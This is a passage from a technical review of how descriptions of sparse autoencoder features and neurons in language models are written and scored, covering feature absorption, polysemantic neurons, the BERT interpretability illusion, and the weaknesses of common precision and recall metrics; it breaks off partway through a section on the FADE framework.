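Neuronpedia labeled a feature of Gemma 2 9B "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but the feature had an activation of zero on a text written from this label, about a button in an HTML template. SAEExplainer described the same feature as references to the programming language Dart and its core library. On a text about those, the activation was 135.5, well above 80.6, the highest that Neuronpedia had on record for the feature.

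The other case is a Llama 3.1 8B feature that GPT-5 had described as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The feature did not activate on a test sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures, "signs" a report and "sends" it. SAEExplainer described the feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text listing such titles produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the previous highest on record. GPT-5's description is too broad because it covers thousands of other verbs as well as "Hates".

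SAEExplainer's labels may instead be too narrow. During training, a candidate's score was the highest activation among its texts, so a description could score well by naming one strong trigger and omitting the rest. The film-title case doesn't show whether "Hates" also activates the feature in a song title or a headline. The zero for the analyst sentence is still good evidence that GPT-5's label was too broad.

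He and colleagues also show labels changing during training. One began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it triggered the feature. After two rounds, the label described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text triggered the feature. But a more specific label helps only if it names the right part of the broader category. Another label changed from HTML tags in general to the opening tag for a table footnote, and no text written from either version triggered the feature. Only the final label, superscript tags, worked.

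### Feature absorption

Better descriptions can't repair a feature that has gaps. One cause of gaps in SAEs is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified and named. It happens when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. The sparsity penalty then gives the SAE a reason to switch off the more general feature:

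1. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction d₁ and "short" by a direction d₂, at right angles to each other and both of length 1. On the word "short", its activations contain d₁ + d₂.
2. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to have an activation of 1, so their activations add up to 2.
3. Alternatively, the SAE can turn the "short" feature's direction towards d₁ + d₂. This feature can then reproduce the sum by itself, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.
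4. The "starts with S" feature is now unnecessary on "short" and would make the reconstruction worse. Training therefore makes it inactive there, while it stays active on other words that start with S.

The reconstruction is as good as before and the penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four properties, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. The SAE learned a perfect feature for each property when the properties occurred independently. But when the second property occurred only with the first, the first property's feature became inactive whenever the second was present. A label naming the first property would then have a precision of 80%, because the feature is inactive on 5 of every 25 inputs the label covers.

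In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short". A second feature is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction is about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but its activation on "short" is about five times the first feature's on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

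Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and set individual features to zero. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore got the first letter from a feature that anyone would label "short".

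The top examples of the main feature are all words that start with S, so they don't show the gap. An accurate description would be "words that start with S, except 'short'", plus any other exceptions. This rule is like "powers of two, except 4 and 32" in the number game, and an explainer is unlikely to propose it, especially when the prompt asks for a short label.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per input. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. But they studied only first letters, and absorption may be rarer for other properties. Every word has a first letter, so a very large number of more specific features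 could take over from a first-letter feature.

Absorption could also explain why hit rates fall in wider SAEs, since a larger dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of general ones. Tian and colleagues mention absorption as one cause of low hit rates, but they didn't measure how much of the decline it accounts for.

### Features that drop out under paraphrase

In a top-k SAE, gaps can also arise because only k features can be active on each input, so one near the cutoff can easily drop out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by counting how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. A description based on meaning covers both versions, so its precision falls when the feature is inactive on the paraphrase.

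The experiment used SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and three training runs for each combination. Common features nearly always stayed active, but rare ones often didn't. The table also gives the share of texts in which the last feature kept and the first one rejected had almost the same score.

| Features kept per input (k) | Rare features that stayed active | Texts with a near-tie |
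|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A larger k improves the reconstruction but puts more features close to the cutoff. The active features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. One rare feature narrowly ranked last among the 128 active features, then fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%.

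Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their tests, which included top-k SAEs, hit rates rose with the number of active features and fell with dictionary size. The two studies used different methods, and it isn't clear which differences matter. Tian and colleagues averaged over all features that passed their filters and used new texts with different content. Huang and colleagues looked at rare features under paraphrase, and they averaged the network's activations over all of a text's tokens before applying the SAE. In a further check on Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size with k fixed, and the rate fell from 67.2% to 64.7%, which agrees better with Tian and colleagues' results.

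Training can close some of these gaps. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The same change gained 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and lost 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B, so it may not help much on other models.

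A feature that stops activating when a text is paraphrased may still be working properly, because the paraphrase may have removed the exact word it responds to. In that case, the mistake is describing the feature by the text's meaning.

### "Reasoning" features that follow wording

Several research groups have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning itself or to phrases that often accompany it.

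These features got their name from more than their top examples. Following earlier work, Ma and colleagues compared feature activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary web text, and selected the 100 features with the largest standardized difference (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). This procedure uses negative examples, which ought to help. But web text differs from worked solutions in wording as well as in its lack of reasoning, so a large difference could come from either. Near misses, such as text that uses the same phrases without any reasoning, would have been more informative.

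Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour the wording over the reasoning itself. A recurring word such as "wait" looks much the same every time, while reasoning takes many forms. Suppose that on a piece of reasoning, the network's activations have a component of 1 along the direction for "wait" and a second part, of about the same total size, spread over 100 other directions at roughly 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every component leaves 0.8 of the "wait" part. If the other components vary randomly, as in the paper's model, only about 1% of their combined squared size survives. The model is deliberately simple, so it shows only that this could happen.

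In the first experiment, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Their main tests covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, 45 to 90 of the 100 features became at least slightly more active (effect size d of 0.2 or more), and 23 to 66 became much more active (0.8 or more). In three other models, 43% to 83% of features became at least slightly more active, but in the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% became much more active. The lower threshold is easy to reach because they tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect.

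They then examined 248 features that hadn't responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives were texts without reasoning that raised the activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. False negatives were paraphrases of the most activating reasoning texts that kept the meaning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". Gemini also classified none of the 117 features from the three other models as genuine reasoning features.

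Only the false negatives show that the label "reasoning" is too broad. The inserted tokens and the false positives show that it is too narrow, because they activate the feature in text that contains no reasoning. "Phrases that introduce a worked solution" would be a better label for many of these features.

The result of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini was searching for failures and could stop after finding three of each kind. A feature could therefore fail the test and still be active on most reasoning texts. A random sample of paraphrases would estimate precision, but this test only rules out features that follow reasoning without exception. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning might be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

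## Evidence that descriptions are too narrow

In the 2023 audit of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, about half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its description. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a label based on top examples may name only one of them.

### How one group of inputs hides another

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are about chess and 9,000 about tax law. Activations in both groups are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 6 for chess and 3 for tax law. The 40 strongest activations are then those above about 7.75. About 40 chess sentences exceed that level, compared with an expected 0.01 tax sentences. An explainer given the top 40 will write "chess", a description with a recall of 10%.

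Forty random active sentences would include about 36 on tax law and four on chess. A sample of 40 would include no chess only 1.5% of the time, but a sample of five would include none 59% of the time. Random examples can also leave out a group, but it is usually a small one, and a description that covers only tax law still has a recall of 90%.

A broader label doesn't solve the problem when a feature responds to unrelated topics. "Lemons" can become "citrus fruit", but any short phrase that covers both chess and tax law will also cover most other topics, so an accurate description has to be a list.

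### The BERT illusion

The best-known demonstration is an older one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and ranked the sentences of each corpus separately. These were the top sentences for neuron 221 in three of the corpora:

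| Corpus | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, after an opening date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Any one of these lists would support a confident label, and that label would fail on the other two corpora.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which kind it was. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, 27 of the 33 random-direction sets and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four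 corpora.

The result for random directions is more troubling, because their top sentences were as consistent as those of the neurons even though nobody had reason to think these directions represented a concept. A shared pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction in this model represents that pattern or anything else.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- Each corpus occupies its own region of the model's activation space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction can therefore be of an unrelated kind in each corpus.
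- Sentences with similar meanings lie close together. If one sentence has a very high activation, its neighbours probably do too, so the top ten share a topic even if the direction has no meaning of its own. A measure of this effect was more than twice as high for directions with a pattern as for those without one.
- Annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The number of patterns they reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6, depending on the annotator.

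The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, or even the most unusual 10%.

Some neurons did have a meaning that held across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the trends in one corpus did not carry over to the rest.

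Pooling the corpora would not have fixed this. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one corpus and missed the pattern in the other. Ranking each corpus separately keeps both patterns. A description based on one corpus, however large, is best read as a claim about that kind of text.

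The study looked at whole sentences in an old model, and SAE features may be less affected. Van der Ben and colleagues compared descriptions across corpora and found that they stayed similar. The descriptions' scores varied, but they varied just as much when the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, so differences between corpora can't be the whole explanation. The corpus did affect which features they could describe. Of 300 candidate features in one small model, 258 were active somewhere in a sample of the Pile and 215 in a sample of Wikipedia.

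### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature responds to several things, an obvious remedy is to write several descriptions. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. Rank excerpts from a web corpus by the feature's average activation over the excerpt, and take 1,000 of them spread evenly over the top 1%.
2. Sort these excerpts into five clusters by similarity of meaning.
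3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and ask for a description of each.

OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include both personal experiences or opinions and indefinite articles.

Gemini writes ten texts that fit each description. The description's score (AUC) is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. Each row of the table covers about 60 features.

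| Features | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates PRISM's performance, because the best of five descriptions will look good even if all five are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, and with descriptions of random text it scored 0.68. On average, PRISM's descriptions were about as good as OpenAI's single ones. PRISM's four lower-scoring descriptions averaged 0.60, compared with about 0.49 for the misassigned ones, so the extra descriptions do seem to contain some information about the neurons. For SAE features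 there was no clear gain.

The score is also weak evidence of whether a description is too narrow. It tests whether texts that fit the description activate the feature, which is closer to precision than to recall. An example in *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating descriptions, shows how far the two can differ. Texts written from one description of a Llama 3.1 8B neuron activated the neuron well, but the description scored close to zero on a measure of whether the neuron's high activations are exclusive to the concept described. A second description did worse on the first test and much better on the second.

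How much of a feature PRISM covers depends on how often the feature is active. If the 10,000 active sentences about chess and tax came from a corpus of a million, the top 1% would include all of them. In a corpus of 20,000, the top 1% would be only the strongest 200, nearly all about chess, so the five clusters would be five kinds of chess sentence.

Kopf and colleagues also described GPT-2 XL's neurons using excerpts that ranked lower by activation. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter of excerpts, the same as for the top 1%, but only 0.74 for the second-lowest quarter and 0.69 for the lowest, which is hardly better than descriptions of random text. The lower activations could still have meaning despite these scores, because an accurate description of texts that activate a neuron less than usual should produce more such texts, and would then score below 0.5. The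 result for the top quarter suggests that an explainer can use examples from a range 25 times as wide as the top 1% without writing worse descriptions.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) also starts from top examples, but it clusters explanations instead of inputs. GPT-4o writes several long explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o then refines one condition from each group for up to five rounds, guided by how well the condition predicts the neuron's activations. In tests on four layers in each of three models, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.60 to 0.66 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

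That gain is evidence for refinement and not for splitting, because the version without refinement used the same groups. Liu and colleagues offer only examples to compare their method with single descriptions, and these raise doubts about the number of meanings it assigns to a neuron. One neuron's three descriptions are the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each description covers the one before it, so if the last is right, the other two are unnecessary. Another neuron ended with six descriptions, three of which concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in computer code. One of GPT-4o's first explanations for this neuron was that it responds to words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six mentions them. So the method can also lose a group that the explainer had already identified.

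### Top examples compared with the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested the choice of examples more directly. For each of more than 500 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B, an explainer model wrote three descriptions: one from the strongest examples, one from random active examples and one from examples spread evenly over the activation range. Another model then used each description to pick out the active passages from a set of 100 active and 100 inactive ones. Ten of the active passages came from each tenth of the activation range.

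The difference was small. Descriptions based on top examples had a median score of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for both of the others. In a similar test on individual tokens, the top-example descriptions scored 0.73, against 0.76 and 0.77. They scored highest on a measure based on text similarity, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

These medians combine two larger effects that partly cancel. Descriptions based on top examples were narrower. They were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially those with weak activations. Half of the test passages were inactive, so a narrow description could make up much of its loss on active passages by doing better on inactive ones. The two effects would balance differently in ordinary text, where any one feature is nearly always inactive.

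Two features show that either set of examples can produce the worse description. The explainer described the first feature from top examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range showed that it also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy", and including these raised the score from 0.74 to 0.93. The second feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer described the feature this way from the top examples and scored 0.89. It scored only 0.54 with examples from the whole range, which led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles.

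The closest thing to a later replication points the other way. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) described features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate one block of a model. Their descriptions scored best when they used top examples from 2.3 billion tokens, ahead of examples from the whole activation range in 24 million tokens. Because one corpus was almost a hundred times larger, the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of examples mattered. Golimblevskaia and colleagues still consider the whole range more faithful to what a feature generally does.

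Even without better evidence, some researchers have started giving the explainer examples from several levels of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both describe pipelines from late 2026 that do this.

### Whether the extra groups are real

Research on image networks gives some support to the objection that weak activations are mostly noise, and that a description of the strongest inputs therefore leaves out little of interest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. Earlier methods of this kind had looked only at the top 0.5% of activations. *Explaining Deep Neural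 Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which continues this work, reports that the labels for the weakest ranges were often things like "sky or blue" and were the same for most neurons. After also applying the method to untrained networks, the study concluded that these activations are unspecialized. But it found nothing in the quality of the labels to justify ignoring the full range.

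There is evidence that different levels of activation serve different functions in language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons' activations on texts from known categories, such as four kinds of news. In many neurons, each category had its own typical range. In one Llama neuron, texts near the middle of the neuron's range were about chips and processors, and those near the top mixed technology with business. Suppressing only one category's range to erase that category from a model did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories than suppressing whole neurons. Some of that reduction is unsurprising, since a smaller intervention should do less damage whatever the ranges mean. Haider and colleagues also chose the categories in advance, so the experiment can't show that a clustering program would find the same groups.

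Clustering can split a single meaning into pieces. PRISM always produces five clusters, and for one neuron, Gemini mentioned units of time in its descriptions of almost all five, which suggests they shared one meaning. PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are, so readers can spot such cases. Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid a fixed number by grouping inputs according to which earlier parts of the model caused the activation. They found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 4.5 in layer 7, but they warn that their settings may split features too finely. One feature in layer 12 had several clusters with no obvious common theme. When they kept only the words that had contributed most to the activation, they found that the clusters all involved referring to something specific or already mentioned, with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

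Counting clusters is therefore a poor way to decide how many meanings a feature has. Adding a description to a list never lowers its recall, so a long enough list will cover everything. An extra description is useful if new texts that fit it activate the feature and if it covers active inputs that the others miss. For the feature in the first example, adding "tax law" to "chess" meets both conditions and raises recall from 10% to 100%. Splitting "chess" into "chess openings" and "chess endgames" adds a description without raising recall.

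## Why common scores miss these errors

The GPT-4 descriptions in the 2023 audit had all scored well in OpenAI's evaluation, yet many were too broad, too narrow or both. A score depends on which inputs the test includes, and the usual tests include few that would reveal either error.

### Five ways to score a description

In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, compared several scoring methods. It gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

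The simplest method is to show people the feature's top examples and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, because it ignores inputs that leave the feature inactive. It also measures recall only among the strongest activations. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but not on "stop" alone. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad but would get a perfect score. So would "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, if "won't stop" isn't among the top examples.

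In simulation, OpenAI's original method, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token in a set of excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This score can measure both precision and recall, but only if the excerpts contain suitable inputs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) computed the score on 50 excerpts that all activate the feature, so the only inactive inputs were other tokens in those excerpts. EleutherAI considers simulation biased toward recall, since a model that predicted activation on every "stop" would still score well.

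In detection, which is simpler, a language model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI used five active passages from each tenth of the activation range, plus 20 random inactive ones. The active passages measure recall, including at weak activations, and the inactive ones are meant to measure precision.

In fuzzing, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the marks are on the active tokens. Correct marks test recall, while wrong marks test a limited kind of precision, which is whether the description separates active tokens from their neighbours. EleutherAI placed the wrong marks at random, so they mostly fell on unrelated words, which the description "the word 'stop'" excludes as easily as an accurate one would. The language model still did very badly at spotting the wrong marks, possibly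 because the task was too hard.

Generation is the precision test described earlier, which counts how many new texts written from the description activate the feature. "The word 'stop'" should score poorly, but "'stop' after 'don't'" gets a perfect score because the description doesn't prompt the model to write "won't stop". When EleutherAI ran this test on 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction failed to produce texts that activated the feature.

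At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $125 with either detection or fuzzing, compared with $4,700 with simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score.

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) still used a small version of detection to compute its AutoInterp score. GPT-4o mini described each neuron from its top examples, then classified ten active passages, drawn in proportion to activation, and ten inactive ones. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* calls this kind of score "average precision", but the formula it gives is for accuracy.

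### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A neuron sees six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on pets, so on the first three. The table compares four descriptions by recall, precision and overlap, which is the number of images that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are either:

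overlap = |E ∩ C| / |E ∪ C|

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision. Of these three scores, only overlap identifies "pet" as the best description. The more familiar F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks descriptions in the same order as overlap because F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

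Overlap doesn't show whether a description is too narrow or too broad. For the citrus feature in the first section, the overlap is 25% for "lemons", which is too narrow, and 20% for "fruit", which is too broad. Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting as well.

### Halving and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests of the scores. They start with a neuron, the concept that describes it best, and labels that mark which inputs contain the concept. The Missing Labels Test removes each label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test roughly doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

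They applied the tests to 18 scores, using real neurons from image and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. The table shows some of the results for real neurons.

| Score | Fell when labels were halved | Fell when labels were doubled |
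|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, overlap, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. EleutherAI reports it for detection and fuzzing. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, estimates the same quantity. AUC, another common score, is the probability that the description fits a random active input better than a random inactive one. Balanced accuracy and AUC usually fall when a description is too narrow, but often don't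 when it is too broad.

The failures come mainly from rare features. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the doubling test for neurons active on more than 10% of inputs. Suppose a feature is active on a small share p of inputs and its description fits perfectly. Doubling the positive labels then mislabels a share of about p of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by only p/2. If p is 1 in 100,000, it falls from 1 to 0.999995. But overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation from 1 to about 0.71, however rare the feature is.

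Correlation loses this advantage when top examples make up half the sample, as in OpenAI's evaluation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones. The random inputs rarely include anything that a broad description wrongly covers, so the score behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the poor results in the 2023 audit to this.

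It explains the low precision in that audit better than the low recall. The Missing Labels Test removes labels at random, so the strongest inputs are as likely to lose theirs as the weakest. A description that is too narrow, however, usually fits the strongest inputs and misses the weaker ones. For the feature that responds to chess and tax law, "chess" would fit all 25 top examples. If the corpus has a million sentences, and 9,000 of them are about tax and activate the feature, a random sample of 25 would include none of those 9,000 about four times in five. Scoring on a mix of top and random examples can therefore also fail to show that a description is too narrow, even though that score usually fell when the test halved the labels.

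In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on random inputs reached 0.88, and recall reached 0.67. When half the inputs were top examples, correlation dropped to 0.66. Correlation between ranks instead of values, on the same kind of mixed sample, reached 0.34. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* use this last score.

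### Why random negatives seldom help

Detection is a weak test of precision, even though it includes inactive passages. An inactive passage can show that a description is too broad only if the description covers it, and descriptions rarely cover random passages.

Suppose a feature is active on 1 input in 100,000, and its description covers those inputs and an equal number of inactive ones, so its precision is 50%. The description wrongly covers about 1 in 100,000 inactive inputs, so a test that samples 50 of them at random will include a false positive about once in 2,000 tests. In the rest, the description's measured precision is 100% if the language model applies it correctly.

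More generally, if the feature is active on a share p of inputs and the description covers k times as many, a test with m random negatives includes at least one false positive with a probability of about

1 − (1 − (k − 1)p)^m

With p at 1 in 100,000 and m at 50, even very broad descriptions usually escape.

| Description covers | Precision | Chance of a false positive in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times too many inputs | 50% | 0.05% |
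| 10 times too many | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 times too many | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 times too many | 0.1% | 39% |

One false positive also lowers the score only slightly, from 100% to 99% accuracy in a test with 50 active and 50 inactive inputs. For the description with 50% precision, the test would need about 69,000 random negatives to have an even chance of including even one false positive.

Random negatives are more useful for common features. If a feature is active on 1% of passages and its description covers twice as many, 50 random negatives will include at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Random negatives can also expose descriptions vague enough to cover much of ordinary text, such as the previous section's example about words near prepositions and articles. But most SAE features are rare by design, and EleutherAI expects the problem to grow as larger dictionaries produce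 rarer and more specific features. Tests with near misses, or with the neighbouring features in McCann's discrimination score, avoid this problem because they use inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

### Why generated texts favour narrow descriptions

Generation tests can detect a description that is too broad, but they don't penalize one that is too narrow, as the "stop" example showed.

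Comparing the new texts with ordinary ones doesn't solve this. Such a test usually counts every ordinary text as not fitting the description, though a few do. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the labels are therefore incomplete from the start, much as they are after the Missing Labels Test removes half of them. Researchers deal with this by choosing scores that missing labels hardly affect, such as PRISM's AUC, which compares the feature's activations on new and ordinary texts, or the difference in mean activation between the two groups. When Oikarinen and colleagues halved the labels, AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons and the difference in means for 60%, so neither score reliably detects a narrow description.

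The difference in means can even favor explanations that are too narrow, as SAEExplainer's training can. If the citrus feature activates at an average of 10 on lemons and 8 on other citrus fruit, the explanation "lemons" will score higher than "citrus fruit".

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated texts with another test. The 2023 audit did this by measuring precision on new sentences and recall on existing text. Another option is to have a model judge whether each existing text fits the description, instead of assuming that only the generated texts do.

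### Asking people about all inputs

Although correlation over random inputs is a good score, human studies still use top examples, mainly because of cost. Someone has to judge whether the description fits each input, which for 50,000 images costs about $600 for one description of one neuron. A small random sample is cheaper, but it may contain no image that fits the description.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did such a study much more cheaply. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to guess which images the description covers. They were then more likely to draw images that they expected to contribute more to the correlation. This contribution is largest when the neuron is highly active and the description fits. They spread a fifth of the probability evenly across all images. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weighted each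 image by p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability under their method. This reduced the number of images they needed by a factor of about 13.

Human error was the other problem, since online raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images fit a description, a rater with that error rate would pick out about 38 of them, along with about 11,500 images that don't fit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine ratings with a prior probability that the description fits. With a prior of 5%, three yeses raise the probability to 66%. Two yeses and a no raise it to only 15%, whereas a majority vote would treat the image as a certain fit. This method needed about a third as many ratings for the same accuracy.

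Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to explain the full range of activations. Two methods that use large language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to MAIA and DnD's focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which made their descriptions too specific.

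The average correlations were low, at about 0.2 for the best method, Linear Explanations. Its lead is also less certain than it looks, because it chooses its descriptions using SigLIP, which also supplied the prior for the main results. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, on one of the two models Linear Explanations averaged 0.245 with the SigLIP prior but 0.102 with a prior that was the same for every image. The runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, fell from 0.157 to 0.093. Without the SigLIP prior, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in either model.

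The savings depend on having a model that recognizes the concept and takes little compute to run. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, when SigLIP recognized the concept almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by an average of 9% with SigLIP-guided sampling and 68% with uniform sampling. When SigLIP did little better than chance, both methods were off by about 27%. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgments per neuron, so a small human study may not be worth its cost. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues think language-model methods might do better on SAE features, which usually have fewer meanings than neurons.

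### Several scores for one description

*FADE* avoids relying on a single number. It gives each description four scores, using GPT-4o mini as the judge:

- Clarity compares the feature's activation on texts written from the description with its activation on random ordinary texts. It is |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is low when a description is too broad or simply wrong.
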